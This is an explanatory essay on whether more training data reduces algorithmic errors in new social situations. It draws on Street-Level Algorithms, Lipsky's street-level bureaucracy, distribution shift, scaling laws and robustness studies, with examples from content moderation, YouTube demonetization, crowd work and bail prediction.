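# More training data and algorithmic errors in new social situations

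## The question and four kinds of new case

Online platforms use software to decide which posts to remove and which videos may earn advertising money. Much of this software consists of classifiers, programs that sort items into a fixed set of categories. A learning procedure, rather than an engineer, usually derives the sorting rule from training data, which are examples that people have typically labelled with the right answer. Some courts use similar systems to recommend bail, and online labour markets use them to decide whether a worker gets paid. All of these systems make mistakes on cases unlike their training data, and a common response is to collect more data. Researchers disagree about how much this helps when a case is unfamiliar because language or social norms have changed.

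In *Street–Level Algorithms*, a paper on automated decisions about people, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) described a moderation classifier judging a post that contains a slur coined after the platform collected its training data. They argued that even a fair and transparent classifier will probably get the post wrong, and with high confidence.

### How a classifier reaches a wrong answer with confidence

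Suppose moderators have marked each of 200,000 old posts "remove" or "keep". The software turns every post into a list of numbers, written x, and a formula with many adjustable weights computes two scores from x, one for each label. A step called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If r is the score for "remove" and k the score for "keep", then

P(remove) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(k)).

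Training sets the weights. For each old post, the procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the moderators' label. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty over the collection.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The inputs for which the two scores are equal form the decision boundary, which separates cases the classifier will treat differently. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announced a moderation model that works another way, describes ordinary training as a method to "indirectly infer a decision boundary" from many labelled examples. The old posts determine where the boundary runs among them. But the formula gives scores for any list of numbers, so the boundary also extends through regions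 that contained no old posts.

The post with the new slur still gets an answer because the two probabilities always sum to one and the software picks the larger. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), gives the example of Gmail, which has to file every email under Primary, Social, Updates, Forums or Spam, however uncertain its internal probabilities are. Software has a category for "unlike anything in the collection" only if engineers build one.

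They can build a partial substitute by having the platform send a post to a human moderator whenever the larger probability falls below, say, 80 per cent. This helps if unfamiliar posts get low probabilities, but often they do not, because the softmax compares the labels with each other and does not measure how familiar the post is. For example, a sarcastic post might read "so nice that the ___ are moving in next door", with the new slur in the gap. The slur does not appear in the training data, and the other words appear there mostly in friendly posts about neighbours. If "keep" scores 4 and "remove" scores 0, the probability of "keep" is 98 per cent and the post goes up without review. This is a confident error, a wrong answer with a high probability.

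Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this for a very common kind of neural network. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, a straight path outward from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there each score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the leading score and the rest then grows without limit, unless two labels have identical coefficients in that region, which Hein and colleagues think hardly ever happens in a normally trained network. With two labels,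 a gap of 2 means 88 per cent confidence, a gap of 5 means 99.3 per cent and a gap of 10 means 99.995 per cent. A review threshold cannot catch such inputs, because it relies on the confidence figure, which is wrongly high.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, which pixel values cannot, and it does not cover every classifier. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on distance from the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities far from those examples. They reduced the problem in ordinary networks by training them to give low-confidence predictions on images of noise. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) presents a method that guarantees low confidence far from the training data. Confident error is therefore a feature of standard designs that engineers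 can reduce. It is less clear how much this helps with the slur, because a post made up of ordinary words and one strange one probably lies close to many old posts, and a guarantee about distant inputs may not apply to it.

### Distribution shift

Two quantities describe the cases a classifier handles. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label for x, which is 0 or 1 when the right answer is beyond dispute. Distribution shift is a difference in either quantity between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. A change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift, and a change in P(y|x) is usually called concept shift or concept drift. Accuracy on a test set from the original collection does not reveal either kind of shift, because the test posts are as old as the training posts.

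Engineers can detect a change in P(x) from unlabelled new posts alone, and can sometimes correct for it. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that weights each old example by its probability in use divided by its probability in the training data, so that a type of post ten times as common today counts ten times as much when engineers retrain the model. The method fails for an input that had no chance of occurring in the old data, because the required weight is infinite and there is no old example to apply it to.

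A change in P(y|x) can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. In the textbook's example, the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" overnight and the correct label for every dog becomes "cat", while the photographs stay the same.

### Four kinds of new case

*Rare combination.* Each feature of the case is familiar, but the features have seldom or never occurred together in the data. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe how YouTube's classifiers passed fraudulent videos of the cartoon character Peppa Pig under torture at a dentist's. Children's cartoons were nothing new, and neither were scenes of cruelty. Here P(y|x) stays put, and P(x) may stay put as well: the combination can be as rare in use as it was in training, in which case the trouble is a thin sample and strictly speaking no shift at all. (Once the fraudsters had uploaded many such videos, of course, P(x) had shifted too.)

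Even a much larger dataset may contain few examples of a rare combination of traits. If three independent traits each appear in one case in a hundred, all three appear together in one case in a million. A collection of 10,000 cases will most likely contain no such case, and a collection a hundred times larger will contain one on average. Alkhatib and Bernstein make the same point about defendants in bail hearings, whose mix of traits may be so unusual that ten or a hundred times as much data adds a single instance.

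*New form.* A word, image or practice did not exist when the platform collected its data, but the rule that covers it has not changed. The new slur is an example. A ban on ethnic slurs applied to it from the day somebody coined it, so P(y|x) has not changed. But P(x) for posts containing that word rose from zero, which is the case where reweighting old examples fails. Most new forms are harmless. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models cope with changing hate speech, lists "long covid", a new phrase for a new thing, and "doomscrolling", a word built from existing parts.

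*Changed meaning.* An old word or image takes on a new meaning. In Britain, "gammon" meant cured ham until around 2017, when it also became an insult for red-faced, angry, usually pro-Brexit older men. A post reading "typical gammon" would once have been about food. If the platform forbids insults, the correct label for the same post may have changed, which is a change in P(y|x). P(x) also changed, because the word began to appear in political arguments. A negative word can also become positive, as "sick" did when it became slang for "excellent".

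*Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection* (McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when a classifier trained on posts from 2019 is used in 2020, when "Karen" became an insult. Most words keep their meanings from one year to the next, but the 2019 labels don't cover the few new senses, so the classifier will probably miss offensive posts that depend on them. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that classifiers rely too heavily on older associations because the data contain more evidence for them. If so, adding more old posts that use a word in its earlier sense would make the problem worse.

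Which kind of case this is depends largely on how much of the situation x contains. If x is only the two words, P(y|x) has changed. But the whole thread mentions Brexit and a television audience, so if x includes it, the context may be enough to identify the insult, and the case looks more like a rare combination.

*Changed standard.* The content means what it always did, but people now judge it differently. In 2008 mothers protested when Facebook acted against their breastfeeding photographs under its ban on nudity, and the company changed its policy to allow them. In such cases P(x) can stay the same while P(y|x) changes, so a model trained on the old labels learns the wrong answer. Someone has to relabel the old examples or discard them. Fortune (2025) reported that developers who trained their own classifiers had to collect new examples whenever they wanted to adjust the policy, and that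 even the first round of collection was slow and potentially expensive.

Facebook knew the date its standard changed, but often there is no such date. YouTube, for example, withheld advertising from videos by transgender creators as "sexually explicit". The same video earned normally without "transgender" in its title and nothing with it. Alkhatib and Bernstein, who discuss the case, suggest that the training data may have lagged behind a public that had come to distinguish gender from sex. That is plausible, but one could also say that talk about gender identity was never sexually explicit and that the classifier would have been wrong in any year, so the breastfeeding case is a clearer example of a changed standard.

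Real cases often mix the kinds. Di Bonaventura and colleagues count reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group takes up for its own use, among changes in what people regard as offensive, but the word's meaning has arguably changed too. They call such shifts notoriously hard to disentangle and do not try to separate them. The division is still useful because each kind requires different new data. A rare combination requires more examples from the same world, a new form or a changed meaning requires later examples, and a changed standard requires new labels, possibly on the same examples.

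### Three claims in one

"More data will fix it" can mean that more data eliminates errors on new cases, makes them less frequent, or shortens how long they last. Alkhatib and Bernstein dispute the first claim. They describe a common belief that more training data "would eliminate errors of this nature" and reply that culture always shifts. Someone could fully accept that reply and still expect a larger dataset to help a lot.

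An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the claims. If twenty new slurs appear each year, each in 100 posts a day, and the classifier misses 80 per cent of those posts for sixty days until engineers retrain it and the misses stop, it makes 96,000 errors a year. If broader data collection halves the share of posts missed, the total falls to 48,000. Halving the delay through faster collection gives the same total, but the classifier still misses 80 per cent of the posts on the day a slur appears. Neither change eliminates the errors, and the yearly total alone would not show which one had occurred.

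Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for another. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that works directly from a written policy. This supports the value of labelled data for accuracy in general, but it doesn't show how such a classifier handles a word coined last week, or how many weeks any error would last. Similarly, evidence that frequent retraining shortens errors would not show whether the classifier gets the first post wrong. The strength of that evidence would also depend on the drift rate, which is the amount of change from one example to the next.

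There are four competing positions on what to do. Alkhatib and Bernstein hold that data always come too late, because an algorithm can revise its decision boundary only after it has decided the case. A more optimistic view is that few cases will be truly new if the training data are broad enough. Others would give the model written rules to apply when it decides a case, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-safeguard, so that the policy can be changed by rewriting the text, without new examples. The fourth position is that cases nobody foresaw need the judgment of a person who can depart from the letter of a rule to serve its purpose.

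## The view that data always come too late

Police officers, judges and human moderators also face cases that nobody foresaw. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that these people often handle such cases sensibly, whereas software makes baffling mistakes. They explain the difference with a theory of public administration from the political scientist Michael Lipsky.

### Officials and their discretion

*Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) defines a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals with citizens constantly, works with considerable independence and can greatly affect their lives. Its main examples are police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. Part of their independence is discretion, the freedom to depart from the letter of a rule to serve its purpose. Together, these choices can change a rule in practice. For example, if officers never ticket drivers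 slightly over the speed limit, the effective limit is higher than the posted one.

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, gave several reasons why better rules don't make discretion unnecessary. Some situations, such as a police officer's encounter with a hostile stranger, are too complicated for a set of instructions. Other tasks call for a response to the particular person, because the public wants courts to consider the circumstances of an offence and teachers to notice what a child could do. Adding rules also may not reduce discretion. In most American welfare departments, the regulations were so long and changed so often that clerks could reliably follow only the most basic ones. Police officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw.

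### The loop-and-a-half delay

Alkhatib and Bernstein use this theory to argue that an official can refine a criterion before deciding an unfamiliar case, while an algorithm can be corrected only after it has decided. After Facebook allowed breastfeeding photographs, its moderators had to work out whether the exception still applied if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They debated the reasons for the exception and where its limits should be. A trained nudity detector applies its existing decision boundary to such a photograph, and the boundary can change only later, if somebody corrects the result and engineers retrain the model.

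Alkhatib and Bernstein call this the "loop-and-a-half delay". One way to count it is to treat meeting a case, deciding it and learning from the result as one loop. The algorithm completes the first loop with its old boundary, and the correction takes effect halfway through the second, when the algorithm decides the next case of that kind. Faster learning shortens the loop, but the algorithm still decides each case before learning from the result. Even reinforcement learning systems, which adjust themselves in response to rewards, receive a reward only after they have acted.

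Officials don't get feedback any sooner than algorithms do. A judge who releases a defendant also finds out only later whether the defendant came back to court. The official's advantage is that they can revise a criterion without feedback, by thinking about what the rule is for. The contrast between officials and algorithms therefore depends entirely on the premise that an algorithm cannot do this. Alkhatib and Bernstein present this premise as an assumption about the machine learning of 2019 and allow that new methods may overturn it. Models that reason over a written policy before deciding are an obvious candidate.

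If the premise holds, more data can still fail to help for several reasons, which the paper does not distinguish. The data may be out of date because culture has changed, a task may be too new to have any data, a combination of traits may be too rare to collect data on, or the correction may come only after the harm.

### Culture shifts: YouTube's advertising decisions

YouTube's classifiers learn in batches, so they judge new videos using older data. Alkhatib and Bernstein compare them to police officers who supervise street performers. Performance is experimental by nature, and an officer has to interpret a new act on the spot. They describe the videos as coming from a nonstationary process, in which the distribution of words, topics and meanings changes, sometimes abruptly.

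Culture does change, and old data describe an earlier state of it, but the argument also assumes that the change affects the decision, which is often false. Suppose a classifier withholds advertising from any video whose score for sexual content is above zero, and outdated associations lead it to add 2 points when a title contains the word "transgender". The word raises the score of a video about tax forms from −5 to −3, so the video keeps its advertising. It raises the score of a video about recovering from surgery from −1 to 1, so that video loses its advertising. The outdated association causes an error only when it moves a score across the decision boundary. The number of errors therefore depends on how close the affected scores are to the boundary as well as on the size of the cultural shift, and a large shift may cause no errors while a small one causes thousands.

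The evidence that the word mattered on YouTube comes largely from a test by Chase Ross, a transgender man with more than 145,000 subscribers. Tubefilter's *As Pride Month Begins, YouTube Faces Criticism For Allegedly Demonetizing The Word* (2018) reported that he had posted screenshots of videos losing their advertising over the words "trans" and "transgender". According to The Independent, the screenshots appear to show one video becoming "not available for most advertisers" after he added "transgender" to its title. Changing only the title is a good way to isolate the effect of a word, but a few screenshots from one affected creator cannot show how common the problem was. Firstpost reported that YouTube denied that language triggers demonetization and said it uses machine learning to identify videos that violate its policies, which sometimes makes mistakes. Both accounts could be true,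 since a model can learn to penalise a word without anyone writing a rule against it.

Ross's test does not show why the word had this effect. In the Siebel School's *Why Has ‘Transgender’ Become a Trigger Word for YouTube?* (2018), the computer science professor Karrie Karahalios said that an outsider could hardly tell whether explicit company rules or users' clicks were responsible. If someone had written a rule, new training data might have changed nothing. If hostile users had trained the system through their clicks, its data may have been current, and later data from the same users would have trained it the same way. The argument about cultural change applies only if outdated examples were the cause, which Alkhatib and Bernstein present as merely a possibility.

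They also quote an apology in which YouTube admitted that its system sometimes makes mistakes "in understanding context and nuances". That sentence comes from a 2017 YouTube blog post about Restricted Mode, an optional filter that accounted for about 1.5 per cent of daily views. It therefore does not explain the advertising decisions.

The number of errors is also unclear. Dunna, Keith and colleagues, in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, audited the platform and found that videos seldom lost advertising after their public listing. When they did, the loss was associated with the size of the channel and, in ways the researchers could not explain, with the topic. But Ross's screenshots showed the process of publishing a video, so the audit may have missed decisions like his. Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, reported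 that creators wanted statistics on demonetization and its errors. Such figures would be needed to find out how many mistakes a change in culture had caused.

### New tasks: quality control in crowd work

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, people post small jobs such as transcribing a recording. Software often decides which workers to pay by comparing each answer with those of other workers or with a "gold standard" answer known in advance. Alkhatib and Bernstein contrast this software with the foreman of a factory or railroad workshop, who could judge unusual work in light of the unusual job that had produced it. The software only checks whether the work resembles other work, so it cannot distinguish a novel answer from a wrong one. Workers may lose their pay for honest work, and a mass rejection also damages the reputation they need to get more jobs.

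Alkhatib and Bernstein say that collecting more data is not feasible, because requesters often turn to crowd work precisely where the data do not exist yet. A model that scores workers' effort needs a substantial amount of data for each new task. This argument does not depend on cultural change, since a new task would have no precedents on its first day even in an unchanging society. The shortage may be temporary, though. If a task runs for a year and someone checks a sample of the answers, the data accumulate and the errors fall mostly on the early workers. A task that lasts an afternoon may be over before there are enough data to judge anyone.

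Waiting for more data also does not help when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a requester asks workers to name the bird in a photograph of a grebe. Each worker independently has a 60 per cent chance of saying "duck" and otherwise says "grebe". If the software accepts the majority answer from five workers, it chooses "duck" 68 per cent of the time. With 101 workers, it does so about 98 per cent of the time, and then rejects every correct answer. The requester needs a better standard, such as the opinion of someone who knows birds, and a few answers from that person would be more useful than thousands from the original workers.

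### Rare combinations: bail

Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will return for a later hearing, based on the charges, the defendant's history, income and many other factors. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe the hope that such software would improve public welfare, for example by cutting jailing rates by 40 per cent with no change in crime. The software could achieve this on average and still make bad predictions for unusual defendants, who are their main concern. They draw on intersectionality, the idea that a combination of traits, such as being a woman and a person of colour, is distinct from the sum of its parts.

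Such combinations quickly become too rare for any dataset to cover if the traits are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the probability of having the others. If two traits each occur in 1 per cent of defendants and a third occurs in 0.1 per cent, the probability that a defendant has all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 10 million.

| Records | Expected cases with all three traits | Chance of at least one |
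|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |

A court system that handled 50,000 defendants a year would need 200 years to collect 10 million records. Even then, one matching case would be of little use, because knowing whether one person returned to court does little to help estimate how likely the next is to return.

Real traits are often not independent, so an estimate that assumes independence can greatly understate the value of more data, or overstate it. If half of the defendants with one of the 1 per cent traits also had the other, all three traits would occur together in one defendant in 200,000. The expected number of such cases would then be 0.5 in the original 100,000 records and five in a million records. If the traits tended to exclude each other, the combination would be even rarer than the table suggests.

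A model may also predict correctly for a combination of traits that is missing from its data. The 100,000 records contain about 1,000 defendants with each of the more common traits and about 100 with the rare one. The model can estimate the effect of each trait separately and add the effects together for a defendant who has all three. If the effects are in fact additive, the prediction may be as good as any other. The argument therefore depends on the intersectional premise that the combination has an effect of its own. That is plausible for some traits but has to be shown for the outcome in question.

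Finally, a court will meet many different rare combinations. Suppose there are a million of them, each with a probability of one in 10 million, together making up a tenth of all defendants. With 100,000 records, 9.9 per cent of defendants have a combination that is absent from the data, compared with 3.7 per cent with 10 million records. The hundredfold increase therefore removes more than 60 per cent of the unprecedented cases. Alkhatib and Bernstein call adding data in such cases "almost a waste of resources", which is fair for any single combination but not for all of them together.

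### Feedback after the harm

An algorithm can learn from its mistakes only after making them. Alkhatib and Bernstein write that in YouTube's case, the correction came when creators appealed or attracted press attention, and that such a system may make hundreds of thousands of decisions before it receives new training information.

YouTube's Restricted Mode gives some idea of the delay. In March 2017 users complained that the filter was hiding harmless videos by LGBTQ creators. Fortune (2017) reported on 21 April that YouTube had fixed a fault in the filter and made 12 million more videos available, hundreds of thousands of them with LGBTQ content. The complaints came too late for the videos already hidden, but they shortened the time the error lasted. This does not show that more training data would have had the same effect, since YouTube said it had fixed an issue that filtered videos incorrectly,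 which may not have involved retraining. Michigan Public (2019) reported new complaints about restricted videos in 2018.

The platform also gets more feedback on some errors than on others. A creator who wrongly loses income has good reason to appeal, but the uploader of a fraudulent cartoon that wrongly stays up has no reason to report it, so the platform has to wait for a parent or a journalist to notice.

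In bail decisions, the feedback may never arrive. If a judge jails someone who would have returned to court, nobody can observe that they would have. The training data therefore include only what released defendants did. If judges jail everyone with a certain combination of traits, a hundred times more records of their decisions will still include no outcomes for that combination, however common it is.

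### How far the conclusion reaches

Alkhatib and Bernstein conclude that simply having more data "will never allow us to anticipate and prevent these kinds of errors". As a claim about preventing every such error, this would be true even if an algorithm misjudged only one slur a year. It follows from fairly weak premises: new cases keep appearing, some of them fall on the wrong side of a boundary drawn earlier, and the algorithm cannot redraw the boundary before it decides.

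The weaker claims, that more data make such errors rarer or shorter-lived, remain open. A larger dataset may contain examples similar enough to a new case for the algorithm to classify it correctly, and Alkhatib and Bernstein themselves accept that new training data can help an algorithm redraw its decision boundary after an error.

Their argument applies equally to a platform that for one day misjudges 2 per cent of posts with a new slur and to a platform of the same size that for a year misjudges 80 per cent, although the second makes 14,600 times as many errors per slur. How quickly a platform can collect the relevant examples depends on the mathematics of drift and cannot be determined from the four arguments.

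The comparison with officials also has a weakness. Alkhatib and Bernstein show that officials can refine a criterion before deciding, but not how often they do. Lipsky was pessimistic about this. He wrote that teachers and police officers are supposed to respond to the individual, but in practice large classes and caseloads force them to deal with people in bulk and by type. In his earlier paper, he described lower-court judges who set bail without knowing the defendant's background because they had to clear their dockets, and police officers who arrested both parties to a bar fight because they had no time to find out who had started it. An official who sorts people into familiar types in a few minutes is not very different from a classifier.

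Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that discretion can also serve bad ends, and mention officials whose insurance guidelines described racially integrated neighbourhoods as inherently less safe than white ones. Their case studies do not include error rates for officials and algorithms on the same new cases, so a hurried official might still do worse than the software.

### Where the discretion goes

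Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, accept that trained algorithms are inflexible when they make a decision, but dispute that automation removes human discretion. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, where rules were meant to cover everything employees did. Machines still broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers could repair them, so these workers gained a power that no rule had given them. Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that discretion in algorithmic systems likewise accumulates wherever uncertainty remains.

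In criminal courts, judges still interpret the software's output. They have ignored risk predictions, manipulated them and criticised them openly, so a bad prediction for a defendant with a rare combination of traits need not lead to a bad decision. In crowd work, the software makes the decision, and requesters and workers have to deal with its limits. They exchange advice through informal channels about which solutions it will accept.

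This affects the remedy. Flügge and colleagues (2021) read Alkhatib and Bernstein as saying that the algorithm should acquire the characteristics of a street-level bureaucrat. Alkhatib and Bernstein do hope for this in the distant future, but their practical proposals are mostly about appeals and other forms of recourse. Pääkkönen and colleagues would preserve human judgment within the process. For example, a judge could estimate the risk before seeing the software's estimate, and reasons could be required for both estimates if they differed widely. They describe this as an untested idea for further research.

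Their third example, a system that allocated housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, raises a problem that the argument about late data leaves out. An algorithm ranked applicants by their survey answers, which staff at various agencies entered. Different staff judged the same applicant differently, depending on the applicant's attitude and on their own ideas of how the system should work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, found a similar dependence on the people who supply the data. Caseworkers had to collect information about families for the algorithms and do extra work to repair the systems' failures, and decisions were still inconsistent. Such errors can occur in familiar cases and with data entered the same morning, and a larger dataset compiled the same way would contain the same disagreements.

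## The view that broader data leave few cases truly new

Supporters of larger datasets argue that few of the cases software handles are truly new. A slur that reaches a platform in May could have circulated on gaming forums since January. A classifier trained only on the platform's own posts has no examples of the word, while one trained on text from the whole web may have thousands. On this view, most cases that seem new are missing only from narrow datasets, and a broadly trained model can often handle the rest by combining what it has learned. Supporters also cite measurements from many fields showing that errors fall at a predictable rate as training data grow.

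### How error falls as data grow

Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, divided this process into three phases. A model with very few examples struggles to learn anything. In a long middle phase, each new example improves its predictions on unseen cases, and the error follows a power law. The curve finally flattens at a level that more data cannot lower. One formula covers the last two phases:

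error(D) = E + B / D^β

D is the number of training examples, E is the level at which the curve flattens, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used this formula for language models, with one more term for model size. The exponent β determines how quickly the error falls as data increase. Ten times as much data halves the part of the error above E if β is 0.3, but removes only a fifth of it if β is 0.1.

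The law matters for new social situations only if it also holds on cases that differ from the training data. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested this on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. They trained models for eight tasks on between 10,000 and about ten million examples. In seven tasks the test cases came from a later period than the training data, and in the eighth they came from a different set of search queries. More data usually reduced the error on these shifted cases, and power curves with a constant term fitted the results closely. The error fell at very different rates across tasks, as the exponents for four of them show. The last column is calculated from the formula.

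| Task | β | Increase in data that halves the error above E |
|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 0.337 | 8 times |
| Weather | 0.184 | 43 times |
| Flight delays | 0.099 | 1,100 times |
| Relevance of search results | 0.040 | 32 million times |

The larger figures extrapolate far beyond what Rubachev and colleagues measured, so they show only how slow progress can be. A company with a million flight records would need about 1.1 billion to halve the reducible part of its error.

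*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives such exponents for language models from properties of the text, including how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as a model reads more of the preceding passage. A forecast based on a curve measured on one body of text therefore assumes that future text will have similar properties.

### What the constant term contains

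Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the error that an ideal model of the text would still make. Even such a model could not always predict the next word, because most sentences can continue in several ways. Moderation has a similar minimum error. If moderators remove 90 out of 100 identical posts and keep ten, a classifier that sees only the posts will disagree with them at least ten times. Hestness and colleagues write that mislabelled examples probably raise the minimum.

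Researchers disagree about the size of the constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving it out of a fit for six language models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Those curves tracked model size, not the amount of data, but the same problem could affect anyone who forecasts progress by drawing a straight line through past results. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) argues that the constant may be close to zero for models that read long passages. A passage of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) almost never occurs twice, so in any finite collection only one continuation follows it. This argument is little help with moderation, because a post that occurs once in the archive has only one label even if a second moderator might have chosen the other.

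The constant also depends on how much of the situation is included in the model's input. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. More context would remove part of the shortfall, but the rest would remain because the question has no determinate answer. "Typical gammon" mostly belongs in the first part, because adding the surrounding thread to the input can lower the constant without any new training examples.

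Majumdar places whatever depends on "the cultural moment" in the second part, which seems too pessimistic for many changed standards. Once Facebook had allowed breastfeeding photographs, anyone who knew the date and the policy could label an ordinary one correctly. Majumdar's description fits better while people still disagree about what the standard should be.

### Larger collections and broader ones

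A model can make fewer errors on unfamiliar cases simply because it has become more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate the two effects. Researchers first test many ordinary models on a standard set of images and on a shifted set. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between a new model's actual shifted accuracy and that prediction:

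effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy

Much of this work uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce its test set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on the newer images. An ordinary model that scores 75 per cent on the first test would therefore score about 63 per cent on the second. A model that scores 75 per cent on the first and 70 per cent on the second would have an effective robustness of 7 points, because it scores 7 points more than expected. The gap between the two scores would be a worse measure because, as *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) points out, a classifier can close it while becoming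 less accurate.

This measure became important to the debate because of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs from the internet. CLIP matched a standard ImageNet model on ImageNet without using ImageNet's labelled training examples, and it lost much less accuracy on several shifted test sets, including sketches. Fang and colleagues attributed the gain mainly to the diversity of the training images, rather than to the captions or the training method.

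They also stressed that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged. Models trained on random subsets of a collection are less accurate but stay on the ordinary curve. This is strong support for broader data and much weaker support for collecting more of the same. Ten times as many posts from the same platform would probably move a moderation classifier along the curve, while posts from other communities might lift it above.

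Moving along the curve can still reduce errors on unfamiliar images. Researchers usually convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then fit a straight line. If that line has a slope of one, an ordinary model that improves from 75 to 85 per cent on the standard test also improves from 63 to about 76 per cent on the shifted test. It makes about a third fewer errors on the shifted test, although its effective robustness has not increased.

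The measure also depends on the choice of standard test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. ImageNet is unfamiliar to a YFCC model, so the model's ImageNet score does not measure how well it does on data like its training data. Some apparent robustness may therefore come from the choice of standard test.

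CLIP's critics asked whether its test images were really unfamiliar. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled the test images and retrained the models. The models still did well overall, so near-copies could not explain most of the result. In a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they trained models only on natural photographs and found that much of the advantage on drawings and other renditions disappeared. CLIP had apparently done well on drawings largely because its training data contained many of them.

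Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for individual concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Each equal gain in a model's accuracy on a concept required multiplying the number of training examples of that concept by the same factor. If every tenfold increase added 10 points, raising accuracy from 30 to 60 per cent would take 1,000 times as many examples. Collecting that many is feasible for dogs but perhaps not for a rare bird.

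The practical case for broad data still holds despite these criticisms. A platform needs the right answer, and it matters little to the person who wrote the post whether the model generalised or had seen something similar. But the criticisms suggest that broad data help mainly by making fewer cases new, and less by preparing a model for those that remain new.

### When more old data make predictions worse

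Rubachev and colleagues also found a situation where a larger dataset does harm. Engineers normally train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a group of examples held back from training. With up to about a million training examples, taking the validation set from the training period or from a later one usually made little difference. With more examples, neural networks selected on the training period kept improving on that period but got worse on later cases in several tasks, including weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, was less affected.

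A plausible explanation is that more data allow a model to learn finer details of the old period, some of which no longer apply, and that selecting models on old examples favors those that learned such details. When Rubachev and colleagues selected the networks on later examples instead, performance on later cases generally held steady or improved as the training data grew. A moderation team applying this would test candidate models on last week's posts, which someone would have to label, instead of on a random sample from the archive.

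On most of the tasks, networks with about 100,000 adjustable weights did as well on shifted cases as much larger networks, although the larger ones did better on cases from the training period. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that larger models of one type did better on shifted collections of online comments and satellite images. On medical images, a smaller model did significantly better than one 5.5 times its size.

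In another experiment, Rubachev and colleagues deliberately narrowed the training data. They trained flight-delay models only on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested them on flights from 2024, and they trained weather models on late spring and tested them on July. More examples from late spring do not show a model what July is like. They also tried TabPFN, a pretrained model that reads the training examples as part of its input. Adding up to 40,000 examples from closer to the test period improved its predictions, but adding more of the old data could still make them worse.

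None of the eight tasks involves language or moral judgment, so the million-example threshold may not apply to moderation. The results do show that the benefit of more data depends on which period the data come from and how engineers choose the model.

### Combining familiar parts

Supporters of scale also rely on composition, the ability to understand a new whole from known parts, because training data cannot include words coined after the data were collected. "Doomscrolling" is easy to work out from "doom" and "scrolling". In the sarcastic post "so nice that the ___ are moving in next door", a broadly trained model has several clues to the meaning of the word in the gap, even if it has never seen that word. The word's position suggests a group of people, and the model may have learned from thousands of other posts that such sentences often express hostility to new neighbours. It could even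 make a reasonable guess at the insult "gammon", since the meat is pink and angry faces are red.

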